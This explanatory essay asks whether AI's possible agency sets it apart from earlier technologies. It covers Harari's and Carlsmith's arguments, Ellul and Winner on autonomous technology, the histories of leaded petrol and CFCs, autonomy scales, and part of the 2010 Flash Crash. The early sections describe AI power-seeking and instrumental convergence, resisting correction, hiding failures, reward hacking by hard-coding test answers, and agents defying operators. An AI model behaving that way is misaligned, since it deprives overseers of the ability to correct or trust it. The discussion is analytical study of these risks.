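# Autonomous agency as the difference between AI and earlier technologies

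## The claim that AI is the first technology to be more than a tool

Steam engines, electric motors, chemical plants and computers changed how people live, but on the usual view they were tools whose effects depended on what people decided to do with them. A number of historians, philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI may be different because it could come to pursue goals of its own, including ones that the people running it would never have chosen. If they are right, much of what societies learned about catastrophic risk from boilers, reactors and pesticides may not apply to AI.

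Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that spread into most of the economy, keep improving for decades and set off further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Electricity lit streets first, and only later led factory owners to rebuild their plants around small motors. Many economists expect AI to join the list. It would be an odd member of it, if the claim is true, since nobody has ever had to ask what electricity was after. (The phrase "general-purpose AI", in the sense of Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, means something narrower: a system that can perform many kinds of task.)

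### The printing press, the bomb and the knife

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, has made the claim in public since at least 2023. That September, Fortune (2023) reported, he told a London festival that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", and added that a human being had decided to bomb Hiroshima. A year later he no longer counted AI as a tool. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, he contrasted AI with every earlier technology. Whoever invents a printing press decides what to print, he said, and whoever invents an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb, but with AI the machine starts to make those decisions, and eventually decides which new AIs to develop. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he also wrote that Gutenberg's press could copy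 the Bible but could not write a commentary on it, let alone a new holy book.

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Yuval Noah Harari compared AI with a kitchen knife. The owner of an ordinary knife decides whether to cut salad with it or kill someone, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He also said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive and that AIs have already learned to lie, though he described no experiment to support either claim. He distinguished AI from companies, which the law already treats as persons. When Alphabet buys another company, he said, human executives, shareholders or trustees make the decision, whereas an AI could run a corporation without any of them.

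The captions of the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a recording of the same session, include a story from early medieval Britain. The king of the Britons hires Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries win, see that the country is rich and its people are weak and disunited, and take it over. Harari said that everyone understands this risk with mercenaries because "they have a mind of their own", but that leaders who plan to have AI fight their wars do not see that the same could happen to them.

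CleanTechnica (2024) reported Harari's view that computers were not yet powerful enough to escape human control completely, and that the danger came from human shortcomings, above all disunity. *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (数智奔流, 2026), a Chinese account of his conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, reports that he rejected the idea that losing control is inevitable and said that people still had control in 2026.

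### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the systems in this debate start out as language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Formally, if the model gave that one probability *p*, training lowers −log *p*, averaged over the whole text. This quantity is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right word and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Developers don't write a goal into the model at any stage, and the result is a system that continues text.

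Developers then train the model further to make it useful, partly on examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards whatever the procedure measures, which may or may not be what the developers intended. For example, code can pass its tests by merely recognising them and printing the expected answers. Although the reward shapes the system's behaviour, the finished system does not necessarily seek reward, and whether it has goals, and which ones, is a separate question. *International AI Safety Report 2026*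 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on over 100 experts and had the support of 29 nations and several international bodies. The extract in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

To make an AI agent, developers connect a model to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run it in a loop. The model receives a task and produces a first action as text. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to produce the next action. This repeats until the task is done, so a person can type one sentence and come back hours later. According to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this makes agents riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

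An agent can fail by making a mistake, such as booking a flight for the wrong day because it misread a web page. It can also fail because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. For example, an agent whose training rewarded expensive bookings might steer every customer towards the highest fare.

### Damage that stays passive

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the more careful versions of the claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, he argues, the damage "remains passive", however severe it is. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it is not trying to spread. An AI system whose objectives conflict with those of its operators might try to spread, and might be cleverer than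 the people trying to contain it.

Carlsmith restricts this to systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. And that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Thermostats and forest fires fail the planning condition. MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go by building its own model of the game, meets it, although its model covers nothing beyond the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request fails it, unless it writes the plan as a means to some objective. Harari said in Davos, "If they can think, they are agents," but on Carlsmith's definition a system could think very well without being an agent.

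The danger is that an AI may seek power. Money, computing capacity and staying switched on help with almost any objective, so almost any planner whose model of the world includes this fact has a reason to seek them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith thinks it sets AI apart from all ordinary hazards. He grants in footnotes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to AI than contamination is, since selection or design has optimised them to copy themselves, but says they lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

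### Four properties under one word

Copying oneself and planning are different things, then, though ordinary talk of "agency" runs them together. It covers at least four properties:

- Autonomy is acting without a human decision at each step. A washing machine has it from the moment its owner presses start.
- Goal-directedness is behaviour that would change if different actions led to the same outcome. Close a road, and a satnav finds other turns to the same address.
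- Replication is making working copies of itself without a person making each copy, as mould does on bread.
- Strategic adaptation is changing behaviour because of a prediction of what overseers or opponents will do. Drivers who brake for a speed camera and accelerate once they are past it do this.

A system can have any one of these abilities without the others. Mould replicates but does not plan. Bacteria adapt to an antibiotic through variation and selection, without any foresight. A satnav can change its route, but the driver chooses the destination. A goal of its own would be one that no person gave it and that it pursued even against the wishes of whoever runs it.

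Harari's examples differ when sorted this way. In the *Noema* interview he mentions AIs in banks that decide who gets a loan. That is autonomy and perhaps nothing more, since the bank wanted profitable loans and handed over the case-by-case decisions. The Anglo-Saxon mercenaries also had goals and strategy, because they had their own ambitions and considered their employer's weakness before they moved. The knife example could mean either a knife that acts with nobody holding it or one that intends to murder. An argument that starts with the first meaning and ends with the second has changed its subject.

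### The argument in numbered premises

Neither Harari nor Carlsmith sets out the whole argument step by step. Put together from what they and others say, with the conclusion as the last premise, it runs:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies stayed instruments of human decision.
2. Advanced AI may pursue goals of its own.
3. The lessons that people drew from earlier technologies hold only for instruments.
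4. So those lessons do not apply to advanced AI.

Premise 1 is best read as the historical claim that no earlier technology pursued anything. Accidents such as boiler explosions don't count against this claim, though they would if "instrument" meant that somebody decided on every effect. A counterexample would be a machine, program or organisation that kept steering towards an outcome no person had chosen and found new means when someone blocked the old ones. Computer worms, companies and markets are the obvious candidates. Evidence that in each case either nothing was steering or people were would support the premise. Carlsmith counts companies as human agents because human abilities still constrain them and human values still guide them, which is partly a finding and partly a choice of definition. The chapter of Harari's book *Nexus* that the study guide SuperSummary covers places the break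 at computers in general, which would make computing already an exception to premise 1.

The word "may" makes premise 2 easy to assert and hard to refute. A system that pursued the same outcome in many different situations, against clear instructions and despite obstacles, would be evidence for it. It would count against the premise if such behaviour disappeared when testers reworded the instructions, or if it traced back to something a person asked for. AI agents did act against their operators' wishes in 2026, so the dispute is now about which explanation fits. Theory is also relevant, because several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence as a mathematical theorem. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. If he is right, the tendency has not been proved, but it may still exist.

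Premise 3 has had the least attention, I suspect because it looks like common sense.

Premise 3 can be tested by asking of each lesson whether it depended on the hazard being passive. The lesson of putting a containment dome around a reactor probably did, because steam does not search for a way out. Requiring two signatures on large payments did not, because banks devised the rule against embezzlers, who plan and hide. Every lesson that did not depend on a passive hazard counts against premise 3, and every safeguard that fails once the hazard can anticipate it counts in favour. Harari himself does not fully accept the premise. In the Barnes & Noble essay, he writes that learner drivers learn to brake before they learn to accelerate, and he wants AI developers to do the same, which applies a lesson about a tool to AI.

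The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. If advanced AI *may* have goals of its own, the old lessons *may* fail, and only for systems that have such goals. Researchers can also test the conclusion by applying old safeguards, such as isolation, shutdown switches and outside audits, to AI agents and recording which ones work. If the safeguards kept working as agents grew more capable, that would be evidence against the conclusion, whatever the agents turned out to be. Regular failures would be evidence for it, provided that the agents' own efforts caused them rather than careless installation.

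### What hangs on it for estimates of catastrophe

One way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is to start from the record of earlier technologies. Suppose there have been thirty general-purpose technologies and none has ended civilisation. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance that the next one will at (0 + 1)/(30 + 2), or about 3 per cent. But the formula assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones in whatever matters to the outcome, and anyone who accepts the four premises rejects that assumption. Carlsmith argues that a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows and will not resist when people move to stop it, so he finds it hard to see why they would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. A system that hides its failures or resists correction disrupts this process, so years without an accident are weaker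 evidence of safety. Carlsmith instead based his estimate on an argument about power-seeking AI, assigning each step a probability conditional on the steps before. He arrived at about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised the figure to over 10 per cent. Those who regard AI as a normal technology, which people can and will keep as a tool, would assign one or more of those steps a probability near zero, which lowers the overall estimate, although the risk that people misuse the tool remains.

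## Technologies that escaped control without having goals

Long before anyone worried about AI agents, some writers disputed the premise that earlier technologies stayed instruments of human decision. The best known was Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964; first published in French in 1954) argued that modern societies had already lost control of their technology. In his view, a technological process can take decisions out of people's hands even though machines have no minds and want nothing. If he is right, the premise is false, or at least needs rewording, regardless of AI.

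### What Ellul meant by technique

The English title is misleading, because Ellul's subject was what he called *la technique*. In a note to the English edition, which P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes, he defined it as all the "methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", whatever people use them for, and warned that the word "does not mean machines". Assembly lines, filing systems, sprinters' training plans and advertising campaigns are all technique in this sense, because in each case someone has compared the ways of doing a thing and kept the most efficient one.

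Ellul calls technique autonomous because, he thinks, once an engineer has measured two methods and found one more efficient, there is nothing left for the engineer to decide. "But this is not choice," he writes in a passage that the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) quotes in *Autonomous Technology*. "A machine could effect the same operation." Custom, beauty and religious scruple no longer affect which method is used, because the measurement doesn't include them. A firm or an army that keeps the slower method tends to lose to one that has dropped it.

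Ellul also calls technique self-augmenting, meaning that it grows without anyone directing it, as thousands of people each improve what they are working on. Every successful method creates new problems, which people try to solve with more technique. *Technique and Control*, a recent exposition of his work, gives the car as an example. Car makers' innovations spread into mass production, materials science and logistics, while cars brought pollution, traffic jams and suburban sprawl. All of this created work for more engineers.

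In a later book, *The Technological System* (1980), Ellul went further and described technology as "an end in itself". This claim goes beyond his evidence, because something can grow without aiming to, as a landslide does. Technique as a whole would be goal-directed only if it looked for ways around obstacles, and Ellul's account of its growth does not require that.

Ellul also thought the process unstoppable. "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided," he wrote of the technical world. His last chapter repeats forecasts for the year 2000 that the weekly *L'Express* had collected from American and Russian scientists in 1960, including wholly synthetic food and a ban on natural reproduction in favour of artificial insemination. Doctors could already perform artificial insemination, but no country made it compulsory. Winner quotes an enthusiast who was certain that supersonic airliners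 had to follow the Boeing 747. Congress stopped funding the American one in 1971, and Concorde, its Anglo-French rival, last flew in 2003.

Efficiency is a ratio, and somebody has to choose the numerator. Concorde did very well on hours saved but very badly on passengers carried per tonne of fuel. People had to decide which measure mattered before they could judge whether it was efficient.

### Drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

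Winner found the idea of autonomous technology "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and wanted to know why so many level-headed people had come to believe it. He begins by distinguishing different meanings of "technology". Apparatus is the physical equipment. Technique, in a narrower sense than Ellul's, covers skills, methods and routines. Organisation covers social arrangements such as factories, armies and research teams. In a power station, the turbine is apparatus, the start-up procedure is technique, and the electricity company that runs the station is an organisation.

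People usually think of technology as a tool that someone chooses and uses to get a result. That describes a hammer much better than it describes the electricity supply, because almost nobody sees the whole supply system and most people's only part in it is flicking a switch.

Winner's best example of losing control is a small-scale one from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, adopted the snowmobile. It let them do the annual round-up in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people. The reindeer became wild again. They also bred less well, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost cash to buy and run, many families had to sell their animals, and a highly equal society quickly split into winners and losers. Winner writes that the Skolts "never knew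 what hit them", although they had knowingly chosen the snowmobile to make herding faster.

Winner calls this technological drift. People adopt many innovations, each for narrow reasons. The innovations interact in ways that no person or institution foresees, and society changes in a direction nobody chose. Winner rejects the excuse that such effects are simply unintended. Although nobody aims at them, nobody plans to prevent them, and people adopt new technology partly in the hope of benefits they cannot yet name. "Technology always does more than we intend," he writes, and he thinks everyone knows this so well that it has become part of the intention. Drift also makes democratic politics harder, because people organise to defend an interest once they know they have one, and with a fast-moving technology they often find out after the harm.

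Other changes happen because a technology needs them to work. A car is useless without roads, fuel, mechanics and a parts industry, so a country that wants cars has to supply them all. Winner calls this the technological imperative: "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". In his account, people who have chosen a means to something they want must also provide whatever that means needs to work, or go without. He insists that this involves no occult force. He concedes that having a child works in much the same way, but with technology people often learn the requirements only after they have committed themselves.

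Of Langdon Winner's ideas, reverse adaptation comes closest to describing a technology with aims. He defines it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". American school examinations are a modest example. Computers could mark only pencilled squares, so the college entrance tests asked questions that could be answered that way, and pupils practised those. Eventually teachers told the testing organisation that they wouldn't require writing from their pupils unless the test did.

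Winner describes large technical systems that control their own markets, capture the agencies that regulate them, or use advertising to create demand for what they already make. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle and asteroid colonies, and the underlying argument was always that the great team must be kept together. Winner sometimes writes that a system "may decide" to do such things, but his definition of a system includes human beings who act and think. At NASA, the people deciding were politicians with aerospace plants in their districts and managers who wanted to keep their staff.

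### The people behind the machine

Winner's critics hold those managers and politicians entirely responsible. Seymour Melman, an American critic of military spending, complained that talk of runaway weapons technology draws attention away from the officials at the top and how they keep control. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote in a passage that Winner quotes. People in charge can also use such talk as an excuse. Albert Speer, who ran Hitler's armaments production, told the Nuremberg court that there was nothing to stop "unleashed technology". Winner does not accept this defence, but he is interested in the fact that so many people did.

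Believing that a technology can't be controlled can also help make it so. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that "influential people believe that it does", which has real consequences. A minister who thinks a technology is bound to spread won't try to regulate it, and it then spreads. *Technique and Control* similarly criticizes Ellul for playing down the role of governments and businesses. Armies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War led to one of the first electronic computers, and the US Department of Defense later set up the network that grew into the internet.

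Winner concedes that criticisms like Melman's make "a great deal of sense", that his own approach is one-sided, and that a few people do make choices that bind everyone else. But he replies that naming those people leaves a lot unexplained. Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and his designers decided on the ships. When a badly built tanker breaks up and oil covers a beach, decades of technical and social change have contributed to the wreck, and nobody, including Onassis, chose those changes as a whole. "When we think back on it, we do not remember having been consulted," Winner writes. Ellul's blunter answer, according to *Technique and Control*, was that the system shapes the aims of the elite too, which implies that a new elite would soon want much the same things.

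We can roughly test Melman's argument against history by comparing what different owners, under different political systems, did with the same technology. If they did the same things, the owners' interests cannot be the full explanation. If they behaved differently, Melman's argument is stronger.

### Momentum and the dilemma of control

The historian Thomas Hughes studied electric power and reached a middle position, that social pressures and technical possibilities shape a technology together. "The technology does not drive itself," as Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) puts it. Engineers in Chicago and London around 1900 worked with much the same science and equipment, but Chicago ended up with one dominant utility, while London, where local authorities guarded their independence, had dozens of small suppliers running at different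 voltages and frequencies.

Hughes also saw that these systems became harder to redirect as they grew, which he called technological momentum. As a system ages, it acquires debts to repay, engineers with specialised careers, and customers who have arranged their lives around it. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* describes momentum as inertia and places Hughes between determinism and the opposite view, that society constructs its technology. A system can have inertia without having a goal, as a moving train does. People can still change its course, but this becomes harder as the system ages. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's theory, says they are "clearly not free to make whatever they please".

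David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the growing difficulty of controlling a technology as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology or profit from it for change to be easy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience and finds that the dilemma is real but often escapable. It argues that a new technology need not bring a new kind of hazard, because innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements", and regulators who understand soot can deal with soot from a new engine. Regulators tend to fail on the first attempt or two and succeed later. Estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200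 in 2010 as controls tightened.

The same article describes a different obstacle, which other researchers had found in fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, and political pressure pushes officials to resolve that uncertainty in favour of a bigger catch. More knowledge helps only if it is strong enough to overcome the pressure.

### Leaded petrol

Petrol engines of the early 1920s had a fault called knock, in which part of the fuel exploded too early, wasting power and damaging the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working under Charles Kettering at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead cured it. But the lead burned to a solid oxide that soon jammed the engine. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that Midgley also added ethylene dibromide, which turned the lead into a vapour that left with the exhaust.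 Releasing lead into the street was therefore part of how the fuel was designed to work.

People had known since Roman times that lead damages the nerves, as Needleman and Gee point out in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive used in petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The manufacturer, Ethyl, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, suspended sales the following May, and the US Surgeon General called a one-day conference at which many experts warned of the effects on health. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would build up so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. A committee of experts then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further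 studies. Sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory was funded by the industry.

In 1925, two companies could have stopped leaded petrol, and Congress could have banned it. Stopping would have cost little, because sales had already stopped and few cars depended on the additive. General Motors' engineers knew that alcohol also prevented knock, but it had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel, and nobody could patent it. The case looks more like the fisheries, where officials faced real uncertainty and resolved it in favour of the sellers. It fits Collingridge's dilemma less well, because the warning came early enough to act on.

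By the 1970s leaded petrol had built up momentum, because car makers had designed engines around the fuel and refiners had designed refineries around the additive. McEvoy (1979), who wrote a thesis on lead in petrol under Collingridge's supervision, used its elimination in the United States as a case study. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered gradual cuts in 1973. New cars helped, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that manufacturers began to fit to meet other pollution rules. *Getting the Lead Out of American Gasoline* records that the industry lost a court challenge to the petrol rule in 1976 and another to a separate limit on lead in the air, which the Supreme Court declined to hear in 1980. In 1985 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent within a year. It estimated the cost at roughly $600 million a year and the benefits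 at several billion. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990.

The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Europe phased it out between 1998 and 2005 under the Aarhus Protocol, a 1998 international agreement, according to Needleman and Gee. More than a hundred countries still sold it in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Surgeon General's conference.

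### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley's other famous invention, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), did harm that nobody had warned of. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs, which are neither flammable nor toxic. He demonstrated this at a chemists' meeting in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foam and solvents.

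CFCs are safe in a kitchen because almost nothing breaks them down, and for the same reason they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom, which attacks the ozone that shields the ground from that same light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published this mechanism in 1974. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans by the end of the decade. World production dipped, then rose as other uses grew. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over its station at Halley Bay each October had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had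 predicted a loss that large, because the forecasts left out reactions on ice clouds that form in the polar winter.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It committed richer countries to halving their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required them to stop entirely by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Nobody had a reason to stop CFCs before 1974. From then on, they could have been stopped by a handful of producers, above all DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, or by the governments of the countries where those producers worked. Even a partial cut took thirteen years to agree. The EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion over many decades and bring benefits in the trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from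 skin cancer. Some substitutes were cheap. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs switched to water or a solvent made from citrus fruit, or found they could skip the cleaning.

Luck helped as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cautions that letting control lag and then catch up works only if nature does not suddenly collapse in the meantime. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that if the industry had developed bromine compounds instead, there would have been an ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, during the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry. Even with chlorine, scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only around 2066, because the gas already in the atmosphere takes decades to break down.

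The evidence on whether owners matter differs between CFCs and lead. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet its state factories made CFCs too, and its negotiators in Montreal won an exemption for plants already in the five-year plan. The CFC case supports Winner's view, but the history of leaded petrol shows that people in charge could and did choose differently. The Soviet authorities had banned it in Moscow and several other big cities by the late 1960s, while American motorists were still buying it everywhere.

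### Many decisions and none about the total

People can each choose to use a technology and together produce a bad result that none of them chose. Suppose a town has *N* drivers, a tank of leaded petrol saves its buyer an amount *b*, and the exhaust from that tank does damage *h*, spread evenly over all the drivers. Each buyer bears only *h*/*N* of the damage from their own tank, so leaded petrol is the better buy whenever *b* is greater than *h*/*N*. But everyone breathes everyone's exhaust, so if all of them buy it, each ends up with *b* − *h*. With a saving of £1, damage of £5 and 10,000 drivers, each driver saves £1 and suffers a twentieth of a penny's worth of harm from their own tank, but when all of them buy leaded petrol, each ends up £4 worse off than if none had.

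So premise 1 is false if it means that people chose what earlier technologies did to the world. Somebody picks the city that Harari's atom bomb falls on, but nobody picked the children who absorbed lead from traffic. How far that excuses anyone depends on the case. "Nobody decided" is true of CFCs before 1974, but at best half true of lead after 1925, because a few companies and officials could decide the total amount of lead and had heard the warnings.

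The premise holds if it means that no earlier technology pursued goals, and the argument about AI depends on this reading. When a refinery stops adding lead to petrol, the lead does not move into another product to get back into the air. CFCs already in the stratosphere continue to destroy ozone, but they do so passively, like the radioactive contamination Carlsmith describes, and they do nothing to keep CFC factories open.

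All the resistance to controls on these chemicals came from people. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Investigators traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were using it because it was cheap. The emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. Innospec, the last big maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to charges over bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia who bought it. In that case a sales force met an obstacle and looked for a way round it, and prosecutors were able to locate those involved.

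## Machines that act without a human decision each time

A person decided to buy each tank of leaded petrol, even though no one decided how much would be bought in total. With automatic machines, people hand over the individual decisions as well. A trading program, for example, determines when to sell, and the person who started it may not be watching.

Autonomy of this kind comes in degrees. It depends on which decisions people have delegated, how long the machine runs before anyone checks on it, and whether a person can still step in before the harm is done. Stepping in takes time, because someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and then act. A person can prevent the harm only if

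*t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(harm) is the time from the fault to damage that nobody can undo. A pan of soup takes a good while to boil dry, and anyone in the kitchen can manage that. An airbag has to inflate in about a thirtieth of a second, which is why no car has a button for it.

### Scales of autonomy

The classic scale comes from work on underwater robots. An operator on a ship who steers a robot arm 1,500 metres down over an acoustic link sees each movement about two seconds late, so it helps to let the arm do some things by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways of dividing the work:

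1. The person does the whole job and the computer only carries out the instructions.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. It also suggests one, which the person can ignore.
4. It selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. It selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and then has to report what it did.
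8. It does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. It does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. It decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the person does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, people find out only afterwards, if at all.

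*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces recent schemes for AI agents back to this scale, through the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the car levels into six grades of autonomy, from a system that can act only as the person in charge dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. They separately grade how much the system can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can handle. A chess program could therefore score high on autonomy but low on its effect on its surroundings.

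Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent's autonomy by what is left for the user to do. In their example, a user wants help with a report on generative AI and the American economy. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the research and asks the agent for summaries or search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent. A consultant leaves the planning and most of the work to the agent but answers its questions. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

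Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as something developers choose, separately from how capable the agent is, so the model and its tools stay the same at all five levels. An agent that can only do sums is highly autonomous if it does thousands of them unsupervised. They propose to measure autonomy by running an agent alone first, then adding human help until it succeeds. This test does not fully separate autonomy from capability, since an agent might fail alone either because its developers made it wait for approval or because it was not capable enough.

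*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. Whether that is true depends heavily on the definition, because an agent that finishes a small job without consulting anyone would pass Feng and colleagues' test for the top level of autonomy on that job.

These newer scales barely cover how much time a person has to review a request, whereas Sheridan and Verplank included "plenty of time" in their level 6. A user classed as an approver may have only four seconds to read a request, or four hundred requests to read in a morning. Feng and colleagues recognize the danger of rubber-stamping and list it as an open question.

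### The governor and the landmine

From 1788 James Watt's steam engines had a centrifugal governor, a device that millwrights already used in windmills. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens again. If the arms have length *L* and the spindle turns at *ω* radians per second, the arms settle at an angle *θ* from the vertical, where

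cos *θ* = *g* / (*ω*²*L*)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With 30-centimetre arms, a rise from 60 to 70 turns a minute lifts them from about 34 degrees to about 52, which is plenty to move a valve.

Without a governor, someone has to keep adjusting a steam engine's valve. Watt's customers delegated one decision to the governor, how far to open the valve, for as long as the engine ran, and a person nearby could still shut off the steam. The governor does not plan, though whether it has a goal is a question for later. Some governors overcorrected, so the engine sped up and slowed down in ever wider swings. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out mathematically when this would happen.

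A landmine is even simpler. The weight of a footstep sets it off. The soldier who buries it delegates a much graver decision, whom to kill and when, and usually cannot take it back. Mines laid around El Alamein in 1942 were still killing Egyptians in this century.

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines distinguishes weapons by their autonomy, banning mines that the victim sets off. The Claymore, for example, is a mine that fires steel balls in one direction. Armies bound by the treaty may let a soldier fire it by hand but may not fit it with a tripwire.

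A buried mine would rate near the top of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for autonomy and at or near the bottom of their scale for goal complexity. It involves people even less than Feng and colleagues' highest level of autonomy, at which people still have an off-switch. High autonomy ratings therefore measure the absence of people, not the intelligence of the machine.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

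Governors and mines act alone or nearly alone, but trading programs can affect one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, programs that different firms had written for different purposes did so, and American share prices fell 5 or 6 per cent within minutes before rebounding almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and shares. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary.

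Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. Many of them traded the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Buyers' standing orders for it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against falls in the shares it held. Officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that the seller was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm.

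The company had set the program to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". This was reasonable, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next was 1,800. But the program could not distinguish new buyers from two traders passing the same contracts back and forth. If those traders pushed the volume up to 100,000, the target would rise to 9,000, even if there were no new buyers.

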